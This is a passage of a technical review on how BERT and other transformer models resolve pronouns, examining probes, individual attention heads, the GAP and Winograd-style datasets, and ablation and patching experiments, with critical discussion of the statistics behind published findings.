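A harder test is to choose between two people who could each be the antecedent. A 2019 competition on the data-science site Kaggle used 4,454 Wikipedia passages, each with a pronoun and two names. The entrants' systems had to give the probability that the pronoun referred to the first name, the second name or neither. In one example, John sees Julia as he enters a room, and "she" is talking to Mary Hendriks. The pronoun's gender doesn't help a system choose between Julia and Mary.

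Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues (2019) combined the methods of two teams in *Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT*. They took frozen vectors for the pronoun and both names from BERT-large, and found that layers 19 to 21 of 24 worked best. They also multiplied the pronoun's vector by each name's vector, number by number, to give their classifiers a measure of similarity. This is close to a dot product, except that the classifier can weight each product separately.

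The system with frozen vectors chose correctly in 87.4% of the test passages, compared with 89.6% for versions of BERT trained further on the task. It also used 69 other features, including the output of existing coreference programs, but Ionita and colleagues say these made little difference. This result is better evidence than the pair test that BERT's vectors help to identify a particular person. However, a classifier can still learn useful rules of its own, such as choosing the name that is the subject of a sentence.

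Ionita and colleagues support their choice of layers with a single remark and give no scores for the layers that did worse. They connect the choice with an earlier finding that the attention heads most useful for these passages are in deep layers. They were trying to win a competition and did not need to study the whole network.

*MSnet* (Wang, 2019), whose system came second, reports log losses for several sets of layers. Log loss penalises a system for giving the right answer a low probability, so lower is better. A system that always gave the three answers equal probability would score 1.10.

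| Model | Frozen layers used | Log loss on the test passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.489 |
| BERT-base | 9 to 12 | 0.427 |
| BERT-large | 21 to 24 | 0.382 |
| BERT-large | 17 to 24 | 0.352 |
| BERT-large | 13 to 24 | 0.355 |

Adding the layers just below the top helped in both models, which fits the preference for layers 19 to 21. But a system with more layers also has more input values to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. Going from eight layers to twelve made no real difference, given that results varied by about 0.05 between parts of the training data. Wang didn't test the lower half of either network, so the table is no evidence that it would have done worse.

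### Pilots and engineers in English and French

Cosine similarity can also compare a pronoun's vector with those of its possible antecedents. In *The pilot saw the engineer before he went home*, *he* could refer to either man. English speakers tend to choose the pilot, the subject, while French speakers tend to choose the engineer in the equivalent sentence. One explanation is that French has a common construction that can only refer to the subject, so a speaker who uses a pronoun instead probably means someone else.

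Schulz, in *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, tested whether language models share this difference. The study is an undated conference abstract that cites work from 2025, so it is probably recent. It uses 16 sentences in matching English and French versions, with English BERT for one language and CamemBERT, a French relative, for the other. Both models have 12 layers. At each layer, Schulz calculated

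$$\text{object bias} = \cos(\textit{pronoun}, \textit{object}) - \cos(\textit{pronoun}, \textit{subject})$$

A positive value means that the pronoun is closer to the engineer than to the pilot. Schulz then correlated this value with how often people had chosen the object for the same sentence, combining the English and French items:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
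| Correlation with human choices | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.05 |

The correlation is highest in layers 9 to 11. Schulz concludes that the models are sensitive to the difference between the languages and match people best in the upper-middle layers, where earlier work had found information about reference. In the last layer, the correlation disappears and both models favor the object.

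Combining two languages and two models could produce such correlations even if neither model could predict people's choices within its own language. These invented numbers show how:

| Item | People choosing the object | Object bias of the model |
|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 20% | 0.01 |
| English 2 | 30% | 0.02 |
| English 3 | 40% | 0.01 |
| French 1 | 60% | 0.11 |
| French 2 | 70% | 0.12 |
| French 3 | 80% | 0.11 |

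Within each language, the correlation between people and model is exactly 0. Across all six items it is 0.92, only because the values for both are higher in French. The French model's bias could be higher for reasons unrelated to pronouns, such as how similar its vectors are in general or how it splits nouns into pieces. If the English model had the higher values instead, the correlation would be −0.92.

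This would also explain why the real correlation falls to −0.43 at layer 7 and returns to 0.72 at layer 9. It is hard to see why the models' preferences would be the opposite of people's at one layer and match them two layers later. But the two models were trained separately, and which one has the higher average bias could easily change from layer to layer. The correlation would then mostly reflect which model's average was higher at each layer.

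Schulz set out to study the difference between the languages, so a correlation that reflects it is not a mistake. But there is only one such difference, between one English model and one French model, and at any layer it has an even chance of going in the expected direction. It did so in eight of the 12 layers.

The p-values don't solve this problem. Schulz reports an adjusted p-value of 0.016 for the correlation of 0.32 at layer 8. That p-value fits about 64 data points, not 32. The human choices came from two experiments, so each model value was probably used twice, once with each experiment's results. With 32 points, a correlation of 0.32 would not be statistically significant. The correlations above 0.7 would still be significant, but they would show only that the items differ in a consistent way, which the two languages alone could explain.

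Schulz also used mixed-effects models, which can account for differences between groups, and says they support the pattern. Schulz doesn't specify in the abstract whether the models separated the effect of language from the effect of the individual sentence. Calculating the correlation separately for English and French would show whether the pattern holds within each language. Schulz also suggests testing multilingual models, which would put both languages in the same network.

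In these sentences, as in Abnar and Zuidema's two examples, the pronoun's antecedent is ambiguous, so the measure can't show whether BERT identifies the correct antecedent when the text does determine it.

### Layer 6 and the layers above it

The methods agree only loosely on which layers carry a pronoun's antecedent. Layers 19 to 21 of BERT-large are proportionally about as deep as layer 10 of BERT-base, which falls within Schulz's range of 9 to 11. The Dutch weights peaked lower, in layers 5 to 9. The linear probe did best at layer 11, but only slightly better than at other layers. Together, the results point to the middle and upper layers, with the best evidence coming from the competition systems, but they give no good reason to prefer one exact layer.

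Schulz's correlation vanishes in the last layer, while Lepori and McCoy found that pronoun vectors there still reflect their antecedents. Both results can be true, because a pronoun's vector can change systematically with its antecedent without pointing in the same direction as the antecedent's vector. Cosine similarity between the two vectors would miss that kind of link.

The layer where a classifier reads the antecedent best may also be higher than the layer where BERT first makes the link, because residual connections carry information upwards and later layers may make it easier to use. So although *hen* had joined *hon* and *han* by layer 6, before most of these peaks, the grouping may not have come before the link. Still, the layer numbers give little support to the idea that resolving the pronoun caused the grouping.

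The timing fits recognising the type of word better than finding its antecedent. Among 1,720 words that at least one of their probes had tagged wrongly, de Vries and colleagues found that scores for closed classes, which include pronouns, rose on average over the first six layers and then levelled off. The vectors for *hen* followed a similar course. The Dutch probes only had to name a word's part of speech, which doesn't require finding out whom it refers to.

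## Reading single attention heads as pronoun resolvers

A probe has to be trained, so part of its score may come from what it learned in training. An attention head can be tested without this extra training because its weights already show how much a pronoun attends to every other word. Clark and colleagues treated the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and counted how often it was the correct antecedent.

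When Brandl and colleagues linked the movement of *hen* to pronoun resolution, they relied on three papers for their remark that the ability to resolve pronouns is found in single heads and in middle and deeper layers. Vaswani and colleagues printed one example from a translation model. In *Mind the GAP* (2018), Webster, Recasens and colleagues tested another translation model on thousands of pronouns. Clark and colleagues tested BERT itself.

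### From attention weights to an answer

Take the sentence *The glassblower signed the contract and she smiled*, and suppose that BERT splits *glassblower* into three pieces. These are invented attention weights from *she* in one head:

| Start marker | the | glass | blow | er | signed | the | contract | and | she | smiled | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

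The end marker has the largest weight, but Clark and colleagues ignore both markers. Among the pieces of real words, *contract* has the largest weight, 0.12. But they want a whole word as the answer, so they add up the weights of a split word's pieces. This gives *glassblower* a weight of 0.22 and makes it the head's answer, which is correct.

If the pronoun itself is split, as *xe* is in English BERT, they average the weights from its pieces. About 8% of the words in their data were split. The score depends only on which word gets the most weight, so this head scores as well on the sentence as one that gives *glassblower* 0.95.

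In the example, half of the weight goes to one of the markers that are left out, which is a realistic share. In layers 6 to 10, the separator that BERT places at the end of each segment receives more than half of all attention. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 128 pieces, its two separators would receive about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues think that attending to the separator lets a head do nothing. A word's attention weights must add up to 1, and the separator is always available to take weight that isn't needed elsewhere. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words other than nouns attend to the separator.

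Separators collect little information about the whole segment for other words to pick up, because more than 90% of their own attention goes to themselves and each other. Clark and colleagues also estimated that, from layer 5 upwards, slightly changing the attention to separators would change BERT's predictions very little.

A head that gives 0.50 of its attention to the separator may be only half active. The method still extracts an answer from it, and would even if the separator received 0.99. Clark and colleagues report that counting the markers as possible answers makes no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads.

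### Two heads and the word *its*

Vaswani and colleagues built their Transformer for translation. The part that reads the source sentence has six layers with eight heads each. An appendix to their paper shows the attention from the word *its* in two layer 5 heads that they describe as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution" (anaphora is reference back to an earlier expression). Nearly all of the attention from *its* goes to very few words.

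The researchers present this only as a picture of one sentence. A head that linked every pronoun to the most recent noun, or to the subject, could produce the same picture for a well-chosen sentence.

*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018) measured this in a translation model that also reads a neighbouring sentence for context. People marked the antecedents of *it*, and where they found one in the context, the model's attention agreed with them 72% of the time. The researchers also compared attention with simple rules, scoring both against the output of a coreference program. For *you*, attention agreed with the program in 67% of cases, and choosing the first noun agreed in 63%. A high score can therefore come largely from a simple pattern such as attending to the first noun, so it means little without a comparison to such rules.

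### The GAP passages

The 2019 Kaggle competition used 4,454 Wikipedia passages from the GAP corpus, which Webster and colleagues had designed so that such habits would fail. In one passage, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's curling team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". Both names fit *she*, so agreement in gender and number can't decide between them. The correct answer is the first name in 1,979 passages, the second in 1,985 and neither in 490. The researchers found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one in Wikipedia, so they balanced the corpus to include equal numbers of each.

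They trained an English-to-German translation model of the 2017 type and ran the English passages through it. They tested all 48 heads, choosing for each the name that attended most to the pronoun. The glassblower example used the opposite direction, with weights from the pronoun.

When a name attends to a pronoun, information about the pronoun enters the name's vector, and the pronoun's vector doesn't change. So even a head that linked every name to the right pronoun in this way could not directly move *hen* towards *han*.

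The table compares the best head with simpler methods. The ratio is the feminine score divided by the masculine score. Most methods chose among all the names of people that a program found in the passage. The last column shows the results when only the two marked names were available.

| F1 score on GAP | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio | Overall | Overall, two names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
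| Random name | 43.6 | 39.3 | 0.90 | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| Nearest name | 50.1 | 42.4 | 0.85 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Best single head | 58.6 | 51.2 | 0.87 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Three heads with a trained classifier | 59.3 | 52.9 | 0.89 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| Name with the same grammatical role | 67.1 | 63.1 | 0.94 | 65.2 | 69.2 |

The best head did better than choosing the nearest name but clearly worse than the rule in the last row, which matches a subject pronoun with a subject and an object pronoun with an object. Webster and colleagues appear to have picked this head using the same passages they scored it on, which would inflate its score a little. But with about 2,000 passages, the luckiest of 48 equally good heads would score only two or three points above the rest, and this head scored about nine points above a typical one.

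The head's lower score on feminine pronouns comes partly from the passages, which seem to contain more distracting names when the pronoun is feminine. Random guessing also does worse on these pronouns, with a feminine-to-masculine score ratio of 0.90. The head's ratio rises to 0.95 when it has only the two candidate names to choose from.

Webster and colleagues found it promising that the head and the grammatical rule succeeded on different passages:

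| Share of passages | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head right | 48.7% | 13.4% |
| Head wrong | 21.6% | 16.3% |

These figures are less encouraging than they seem. The head was right 69% of the time when the rule was right but only 45% when the rule was wrong, which is roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. Most of the head's success could therefore come from a preference for names in the same grammatical role, or from something that usually accompanies it.

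### Head 5-4

Clark and colleagues used CoNLL-2012, a standard coreference dataset in which people have marked every expression that refers to the same thing as another. Such an expression is called a mention. For each mention with an antecedent, they took its main word (*demonstrators* in *the angry demonstrators*) and checked whether the word it attended to most was the main word of one of its antecedents. Of BERT's 144 heads, they report results for only one, head 5-4:

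| Correct antecedent (%) | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule-based system looks first for an earlier mention with identical wording, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person. Head 5-4 scores within six points of this system on pronouns, although BERT was not trained on coreference. A neural coreference system from 2015 scored 83% overall, but it was tested on complete documents and used its own method of finding mentions, so that figure is only roughly comparable.

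Clark and colleagues cut every text to 128 word pieces to save memory. This removes the most distant antecedents and many wrong candidates, so the head would probably do worse on whole documents. Sentence pairs like those in the Swedish study are much shorter than the limit.

Which words the head could choose from is less clear. The three comparison methods choose among mentions that people had already marked. The method's description implies that the head could pick any word in the text, including verbs and words after the pronoun. If so, its task was much harder than theirs, and 64% is more impressive than it looks. If the researchers considered only the weights on mentions, the comparison is fairer, but the result is less impressive. The code would show which is true, but the project's public page, *attention analysis*, contains only the general and syntactic analyses and lists the coreference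 part as coming "soon".

The paper also doesn't mention separate data for choosing the head. Picking the best of 144 heads on the same data used for the final score exaggerates that score, though not by much. If the test had only 500 pronouns and all the heads were equally good, the highest-scoring head would come out about six points too high by chance. Chance might therefore explain part of the lead over the 47% in the second row, but not the gap between 64% and the 29% achieved by always choosing the nearest mention.

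A more serious concern is that any earlier mention of the same person counts as correct, including another pronoun. In the passage about Victoria Chen, *she* would count as correctly resolved if it attended most to *her*. A method that only looks for an earlier occurrence of the same word is right for 47% of pronouns (second row of the table), even though linking *she* to an earlier *she* doesn't identify the person.

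The published figures don't show how many of head 5-4's correct answers are of this kind. The pronoun column isn't divided by pronoun either, so the score for *she* and *he* could be higher or lower than 64%. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head does well on ordinary nouns because it can match synonyms as well as identical words. If it treats pronouns similarly, it may be linking *she* to *her* because the two words are alike.

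Brandl and colleagues suggest that resolution might make pronouns' vectors more similar. A head that attends to similar words would instead depend on pronouns already being grouped, since it compares a query computed from one vector with keys computed from the others. No one seems to have tested this. Such a head also wouldn't help with the Swedish sentence pairs, where *hen* is the only third-person pronoun and its antecedent is a noun such as *carpenter*.

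### BERT's heads on the GAP passages

In GAP, a head can't succeed by linking one pronoun to another, because the correct answer must be a name. Suresb tested BERT-base on GAP in *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, an undated student report from Stanford. The best result came from head 11 of layer 9, with an F1 of 68.6 on the test passages (71.2 for masculine pronouns and 65.9 for feminine ones, a ratio of 0.93). The grammatical-role rule scores 66.9 on the same passages.

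A single BERT head can therefore choose between two suitable names about as well as a good grammatical rule, and far better than the translation model's best head. This is stronger evidence of real pronoun resolution than head 5-4's score, though it comes from a much less thorough paper. Suresb compared the heads on a small validation set but doesn't make clear whether that comparison determined the final choice. The paper also describes attention sometimes as going from name to pronoun and sometimes as going from pronoun to name.

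The head could choose only among names that a separate program had found. In 7% of the passages where one of the two names was the antecedent, the program had missed the correct name. Accuracy also fell as the distance between pronoun and antecedent grew.

The signal almost disappears when heads are combined without regard to what they do. Summing attention over all heads in the last layer gave an F1 of 27.9, and averaging over the last four layers gave 40.4. Both are below the 41.5 that Webster and colleagues got by picking names at random, although their score comes from a different part of the corpus. This casts doubt on attention flow, which Brandl and colleagues used to trace links between pronouns and nouns, if it starts from averages over heads, as Abnar and Zuidema's version does.

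Training makes a much larger difference than choosing the right head. The BERT-based system of Ionita and colleagues reached an F1 of 91.1 on the same test passages, though it was given the two names. They also report that 66 of the test labels were wrong, 39 for feminine pronouns and 27 for masculine ones. Correcting these labels removed most of their system's small gender gap. That many wrong labels can account for only about one point of difference between the genders, so they don't explain the five-point gap for Suresb's head.

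### Middle and deep layers, or a few heads in them

The best heads turn up at quite different depths:

| Test | Model | Layer of the best or illustrated head | Depth in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Translation | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Webster and colleagues | Translation | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Suresb | BERT-base | 9 of 12 | 75% |

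Webster and colleagues call their head L3H7, but they number layers from 0, so it is in the fourth layer, which they describe as one of the deep layers. Head 5-4 is in a middle layer, just below the halfway point. "Middle and deeper layers" covers all these layers only because it excludes little more than the first third of each network. The phrase also combines results from two kinds of model trained for different purposes.

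It also turns a finding about heads into one about layers. Webster and colleagues published the scores of all 48 heads. Averaged by layer, the scores differ by only 1.5 points, from 45.9 in the first layer to 47.4 in the last. Two heads stand out, one in the fourth layer with 55.0 and one in the sixth with 52.9. The other heads around them do no better than heads in lower layers. Without its best head, the fourth layer averages 46.2, which is lower than the second layer's 46.5.

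In the Swedish result, *hen* had moved close to *hon* and *han* by layer 6. A head in layer 5 could have contributed to that shift, but one in layer 9 comes too late. Whether a head comes before or after the shift therefore matters more than its exact depth, and evidence that coreference belongs to "middle and deeper layers" is too broad to tell the two cases apart.

### *Himself* and the wrong noun

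Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, measured attention across whole layers of BERT-base instead of looking for the best head. They used sentences with *himself* in which grammar or gender usually leaves only one possible antecedent. For each layer, they averaged the attention from *himself* to each noun phrase over the 12 heads. If $a_1$ is the attention to the antecedent and the sum covers all the candidate noun phrases, the confusion score is

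$$\text{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{a_1}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The score is 0 if the antecedent gets all of this attention. If two noun phrases share it equally, the score is 1, and if three do, it is about 1.58. Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each type and averaged the scores over all layers:

| Example | Possible antecedents | Confusion | Score for an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the lord could comfort the wizard by himself* | lord, wizard | 1.01 | 1 |
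| *the lord could comfort the witch by himself* | lord | 0.92 | 1 |
| *the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself* | lord | 0.99 | 1 |
| *the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself* | lord | 0.89 | 1 |
| *the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself* | lord | 1.39 | 1.58 |

A confusion score of 0.89 means that the lord typically gets about 54% of the attention and the princess 46%, a slight preference in a sentence where the antecedent is clear to readers. Most of that preference seems to come from gender. The prince can't be the antecedent, because he appears inside a clause that only describes the lord, yet he draws almost as much attention as the lord. Replacing him with a princess lowers the confusion by 0.10. Lin and colleagues did find that a noun ruled out by sentence structure causes slightly less confusion than one that structure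 allows.

These scores are compatible with the results for single heads. Suppose one head in a layer gives 0.9 of its attention to the antecedent and none to the other noun, while the other 11 heads give 0.1 to each noun. The antecedent's share for the layer is then 2.0 out of 3.1, or 65%, and the confusion score is 0.63. If the other 11 layers split their attention equally between the two nouns, the average for the network is 0.97. A head that resolves pronouns almost perfectly would therefore barely change the published averages.

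Confusion fell by about 0.03 per layer, or roughly a third of a point over the whole network, with an unexplained rise at layer 4. This supports a gradual improvement with depth better than anything in the three papers behind the Swedish claim. But the result concerns *himself*, whose antecedent has to be in the same sentence, and it shows a steady trend with no special role for the middle layers.

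### Poland and the economy

Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, examined all 144 heads of BERT-base for a different kind of link, called bridging. In a text about Poland, for example, *the economy* means Poland's economy, although *the economy* and *Poland* don't refer to the same thing. The researchers took 622 examples from news text and measured what share of an expression's attention went to its antecedent, leaving out BERT's special markers.

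The higher layers gave the largest shares. When the input contained only the two sentences with the linked expressions, the lower layers came next and the middle layers last, except for the first head of layer 5. Six heads were fairly consistent whatever the distance between the expressions: that one, one in layer 9, one in layer 11 and three in layer 12. The shares shrank as the distance grew, until the lower layers no longer linked the expressions.

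Head 5-4 is not on this list. BERT-base has two separately trained versions, one that keeps capital letters and one that ignores them, and head numbers don't correspond between them. Pandit and Hou used the version with capitals. Clark and colleagues don't make clear which version they used for their coreference test, so the two sets of heads may not be comparable.

The measure also differs from Clark and colleagues' because it records how much attention the antecedent gets, not whether it gets the most. A large share may still be very little attention in total. If a head gives 95% of its attention to the separator, 4% to the antecedent and 1% to everything else, the antecedent's share without the separator is 80%, even though the head is nearly idle.

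The consistent heads most strongly linked pairs that were close in meaning, such as *house* and *basement* or *disease* and *infection*. Pairs that needed more context or general knowledge got little attention. The heads may therefore respond mainly to related meanings, which would help with *the economy* but not with *hen*, since a pronoun has almost no meaning of its own to match with *carpenter*.

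### Six languages in one model

The closest thing to a replication outside English is *It's All in the Heads* (Tikhonov and Ryabinin, 2021), a study of multilingual models. The researchers collected 3,961 Winograd-style problems in English, French, Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Portuguese. Each problem has two candidate antecedents, so guessing is right half the time. They replaced the pronoun with BERT's mask token and recorded the attention between it and each candidate in every head.

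They used these weights in two ways. The first method counts each head as one vote for the candidate that gets more of its attention. The second trains a simple classifier on examples in one language to learn how much each head should count, then tests it on the other languages.

Multilingual BERT, which has the same layout of heads as BERT-base, did barely better than guessing. The vote was right 51.6% of the time, and a classifier trained on English averaged 54.2% on the other languages. Head 5-4 might do no better on such problems, because they are designed so that gender, number and repeated words don't help identify what the pronoun refers to. Much of the text that Clark and colleagues used does contain those clues.

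The larger XLM-R, with 24 layers of 16 heads, did better. Tikhonov and Ryabinin trained a classifier for each language, ranked the heads by how much weight the classifiers gave them, and picked the five with the highest average rank. All five were in the higher layers.

| XLM-R, average accuracy (%) | All 384 heads | Five random heads | Five shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, six languages | 56.2 | 56.6 | 65.6 |
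| Classifier trained on English, five other languages | 66.7 | 63.9 | 66.3 |

In the vote, the choice of heads makes a difference of nine points, which suggests that most heads only add noise. But the researchers chose the five heads using correct answers from the same collection, so the 65.6% is probably somewhat too high. The effect of the choice is less clear for the classifier, which still reached 63.9% with five heads picked at random. Information about the antecedent is therefore not confined to a few specialized heads, and a head can carry a useful amount of it without giving the right word the most attention.

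Attention from the candidates to the pronoun, the direction Webster and colleagues used, worked slightly better than the reverse. In multilingual BERT, the classifier trained on English averaged 54.2% with candidate-to-pronoun attention and 52.6% with pronoun-to-candidate attention.

The same heads worked for all six languages, but those languages share one network. Similarly, *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) reports that in multilingual BERT, the same heads often track a given grammatical relation across 18 languages. Neither result shows whether a separately trained Swedish model would have such a head, or where it would be. Webster and colleagues noticed that even among their own translation models, the heads that specialised in coreference differed from one model to the next.

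No one appears to have published a test for such a head in Swedish BERT. A test could use the sentence pairs from the eye-tracking experiment, adding a second person to the first sentence, sometimes before the antecedent and sometimes after it, so that a head couldn't succeed just by favouring the first noun. The test could then compare each head's attention from *hen* with its attention from *hon* and *han* in the same sentences.

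Researchers have since found heads with similar attention patterns in much larger models. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) reports that two heads in layer 23 of a language model focus on the possible antecedents, and on the conjunctions that join them, when the model is about to produce a pronoun. The researchers worked in the opposite order from Clark and colleagues, first identifying the heads by changing the heads' outputs and measuring the effect on the predicted pronoun, then looking at their attention.

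## Intervening on heads: do they cause the pronoun to be resolved?

Head 5-4 gives its largest weight to a correct antecedent for 64% of pronouns, but only changing the head can show whether BERT would do any worse without it.

### What an attention weight leaves out

A head's effect on a pronoun depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for word $i$ as

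$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is what word $j$ would contribute if it received all the attention. The length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ then measures how much the word really adds. Suppose *she* gives *carpenter* a weight of 0.6 and *contract* a weight of 0.2. If $f$ has length 1 for *carpenter* and 4 for *contract*, the contributions have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, so *contract* adds more despite its smaller weight.

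Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of these value vectors in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages from the study by Clark and colleagues. For the separator, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to occur with shorter vectors. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The standard deviation of the lengths was about 22% of their mean, so differences in length would rarely reverse the order of two weights as far apart as 0.6 and 0.2. Short value vectors are therefore a serious problem for interpreting weights on the separator, but a smaller one for weights on nouns.

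They also found that frequent words have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. *Her* is far more frequent than *carpenter*, so a head that links *she* to an earlier *her* probably passes on less than a head that links *she* to *carpenter* with the same weight.

Even a large contribution from a head may make no difference to the prediction. If two heads both bring information about the carpenter to *she*, switching off either one could change nothing, because the other still supplies it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that each head would then look unimportant, although removing both would harm performance. A head's contribution may also have no effect because later layers don't use it.

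### The dispute over attention as explanation

Clark and colleagues published their results during a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights mostly don't. They tested BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. The models they tested had one attention step, near the end.

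One of these networks classified a film review as negative and attended strongly to the word *waste*. Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights that favoured other words, including *was*, and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. The weights also agreed poorly with a measure of how sensitive the output was to each word, with rank correlations that averaged about 0.4 across film reviews and 0.1 across newsgroup posts.

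When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step, the correlations for text classification rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Mixing information between words before computing attention therefore seems to cause much of the problem. BERT does this too, in every layer after the first.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them after training, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others exist. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. Giving every word equal weight only lowered the F1 score for sorting news articles from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights probably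 couldn't have had much effect on that task.

They then tested whether the weights helped a different network that processed each word without its context. For identifying diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions as the BiLSTM while attending to different words. The BiLSTM's weights apparently contained information about which words mattered. On anaemia records, however, the alternative model's weights worked just as well.

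*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate did not settle the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly featured simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, and these are unlike BERT. Neither side's results contradict the finding that head 5-4 often picks out antecedents. The dispute bears on the stronger claim that BERT relies on this head to resolve pronouns.

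### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Researchers have three main ways to test such a claim. Suppose that BERT gives *she* a probability of 0.80 in the gap in *The queen signed the contract and ___ smiled*, but only 0.10 when *king* replaces *queen*. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen after different changes to one head.

| Sentence and intervention | Probability of *she* |
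|---|---|
| *queen*, no change | 0.80 |
| *king*, no change | 0.10 |
| *queen*, head switched off | 0.70 |
| *queen*, head's output taken from the *king* sentence | 0.45 |
| *queen*, same replacement, direct route only | 0.73 |

Ablation switches a head off, usually by setting its output to zero. The later layers never received such an output in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the head's information. Replacing the head's output with its average over many texts reduces this problem.

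Activation patching changes less. The researcher runs the model on the *king* sentence, stores the head's output at the gap, and inserts it into a run on the *queen* sentence. This changes only the part of the output that depends on *king* or *queen*. In the example, the probability of *she* falls from 0.80 to 0.45, half the difference between the two sentences.

Path patching measures the head's effect along one route. The head's output can reach the final prediction directly through the residual connections, or indirectly by changing the outputs of later heads and feed-forward networks. To isolate the direct route, the researcher inserts the *king* output but keeps all later components at their values from the *queen* run. If *she* then falls only to 0.73, most of the head's effect depends on later components.

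Even a large effect in this example wouldn't show that the head resolves the pronoun. The sentence mentions only one person, so a head that copied the gender of any person in the text would give the same result. A better test needs to mention two people and change which one the pronoun refers to.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) describes an experiment of this kind, with the pronoun already in the text. One sentence mentions a nurse, another person and the pronoun *she*. If the model links *she* to the nurse, it should assign a higher probability to the continuation *was caring* than to *was screaming*. The researchers compare the ratio of the two probabilities after *she* and after *he*, then change the attention weights of one head at a time to measure how much of the difference passes through that head.

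A survey, *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), reports that the effects in this research were concentrated in a small part of the network, and lists two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, among the models. But the experiment measures how strongly a model follows a stereotype, so a head could have a large effect on that without helping the model find the right antecedent.

### Switching off heads in BERT

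Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, switched off heads in copies of BERT-base trained further on seven language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases. To switch off a head, they made it attend equally to every word, so it still passed on information but no longer selected which words to take it from.

In every task, switching off certain heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Switching off the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a task of deciding whether one text follows from another. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so that gain is about nine more correct answers. Still, the results show that these copies of BERT could often do without a given head.

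Kovaleva and colleagues also identified two heads that linked words by their roles in a situation, such as *he* and *agitated* in *He was becoming agitated*. Switching off either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. A head can therefore link related words without being necessary for the model's accuracy, at least on tasks like these.

The researchers had less success with pronouns. When they searched for heads that linked nouns and pronouns, the candidates were heads that attend to the previous or next word. Related words are often close together in English, so they couldn't tell whether these heads were linking nouns and pronouns or just attending to adjacent words. They left out the Winograd task because its dataset was too small, so none of their ablations tested pronoun resolution.

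In other experiments, the effect of removing heads depended on the kind of head. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) tested BERT-large on answering questions about a passage. Removing all the heads that attend to nearby words made the model useless, whereas removing those that attend mainly to a few fixed positions lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) ranked the heads in each layer by how well their attention matched the phrases of a sentence. Removing the worst seven heads from every layer left BERT's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions above 80%, over ten points higher than removing the best seven. But in RoBERTa, removing up to six of the worst heads from each layer hurt performance more than removing the same number of the best.

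Whether heads with a recognisable function matter also depends on how researchers remove them. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) compares two approaches. When researchers switch off heads and leave the others unchanged, as Kovaleva and colleagues did, they mostly find no strong connection between a head's function and its importance. When they train a model to work with fewer heads, the remaining heads adapt and tend to have recognisable functions. The second result shows which heads are worth keeping in a smaller model, but not necessarily which ones the original model relied on.

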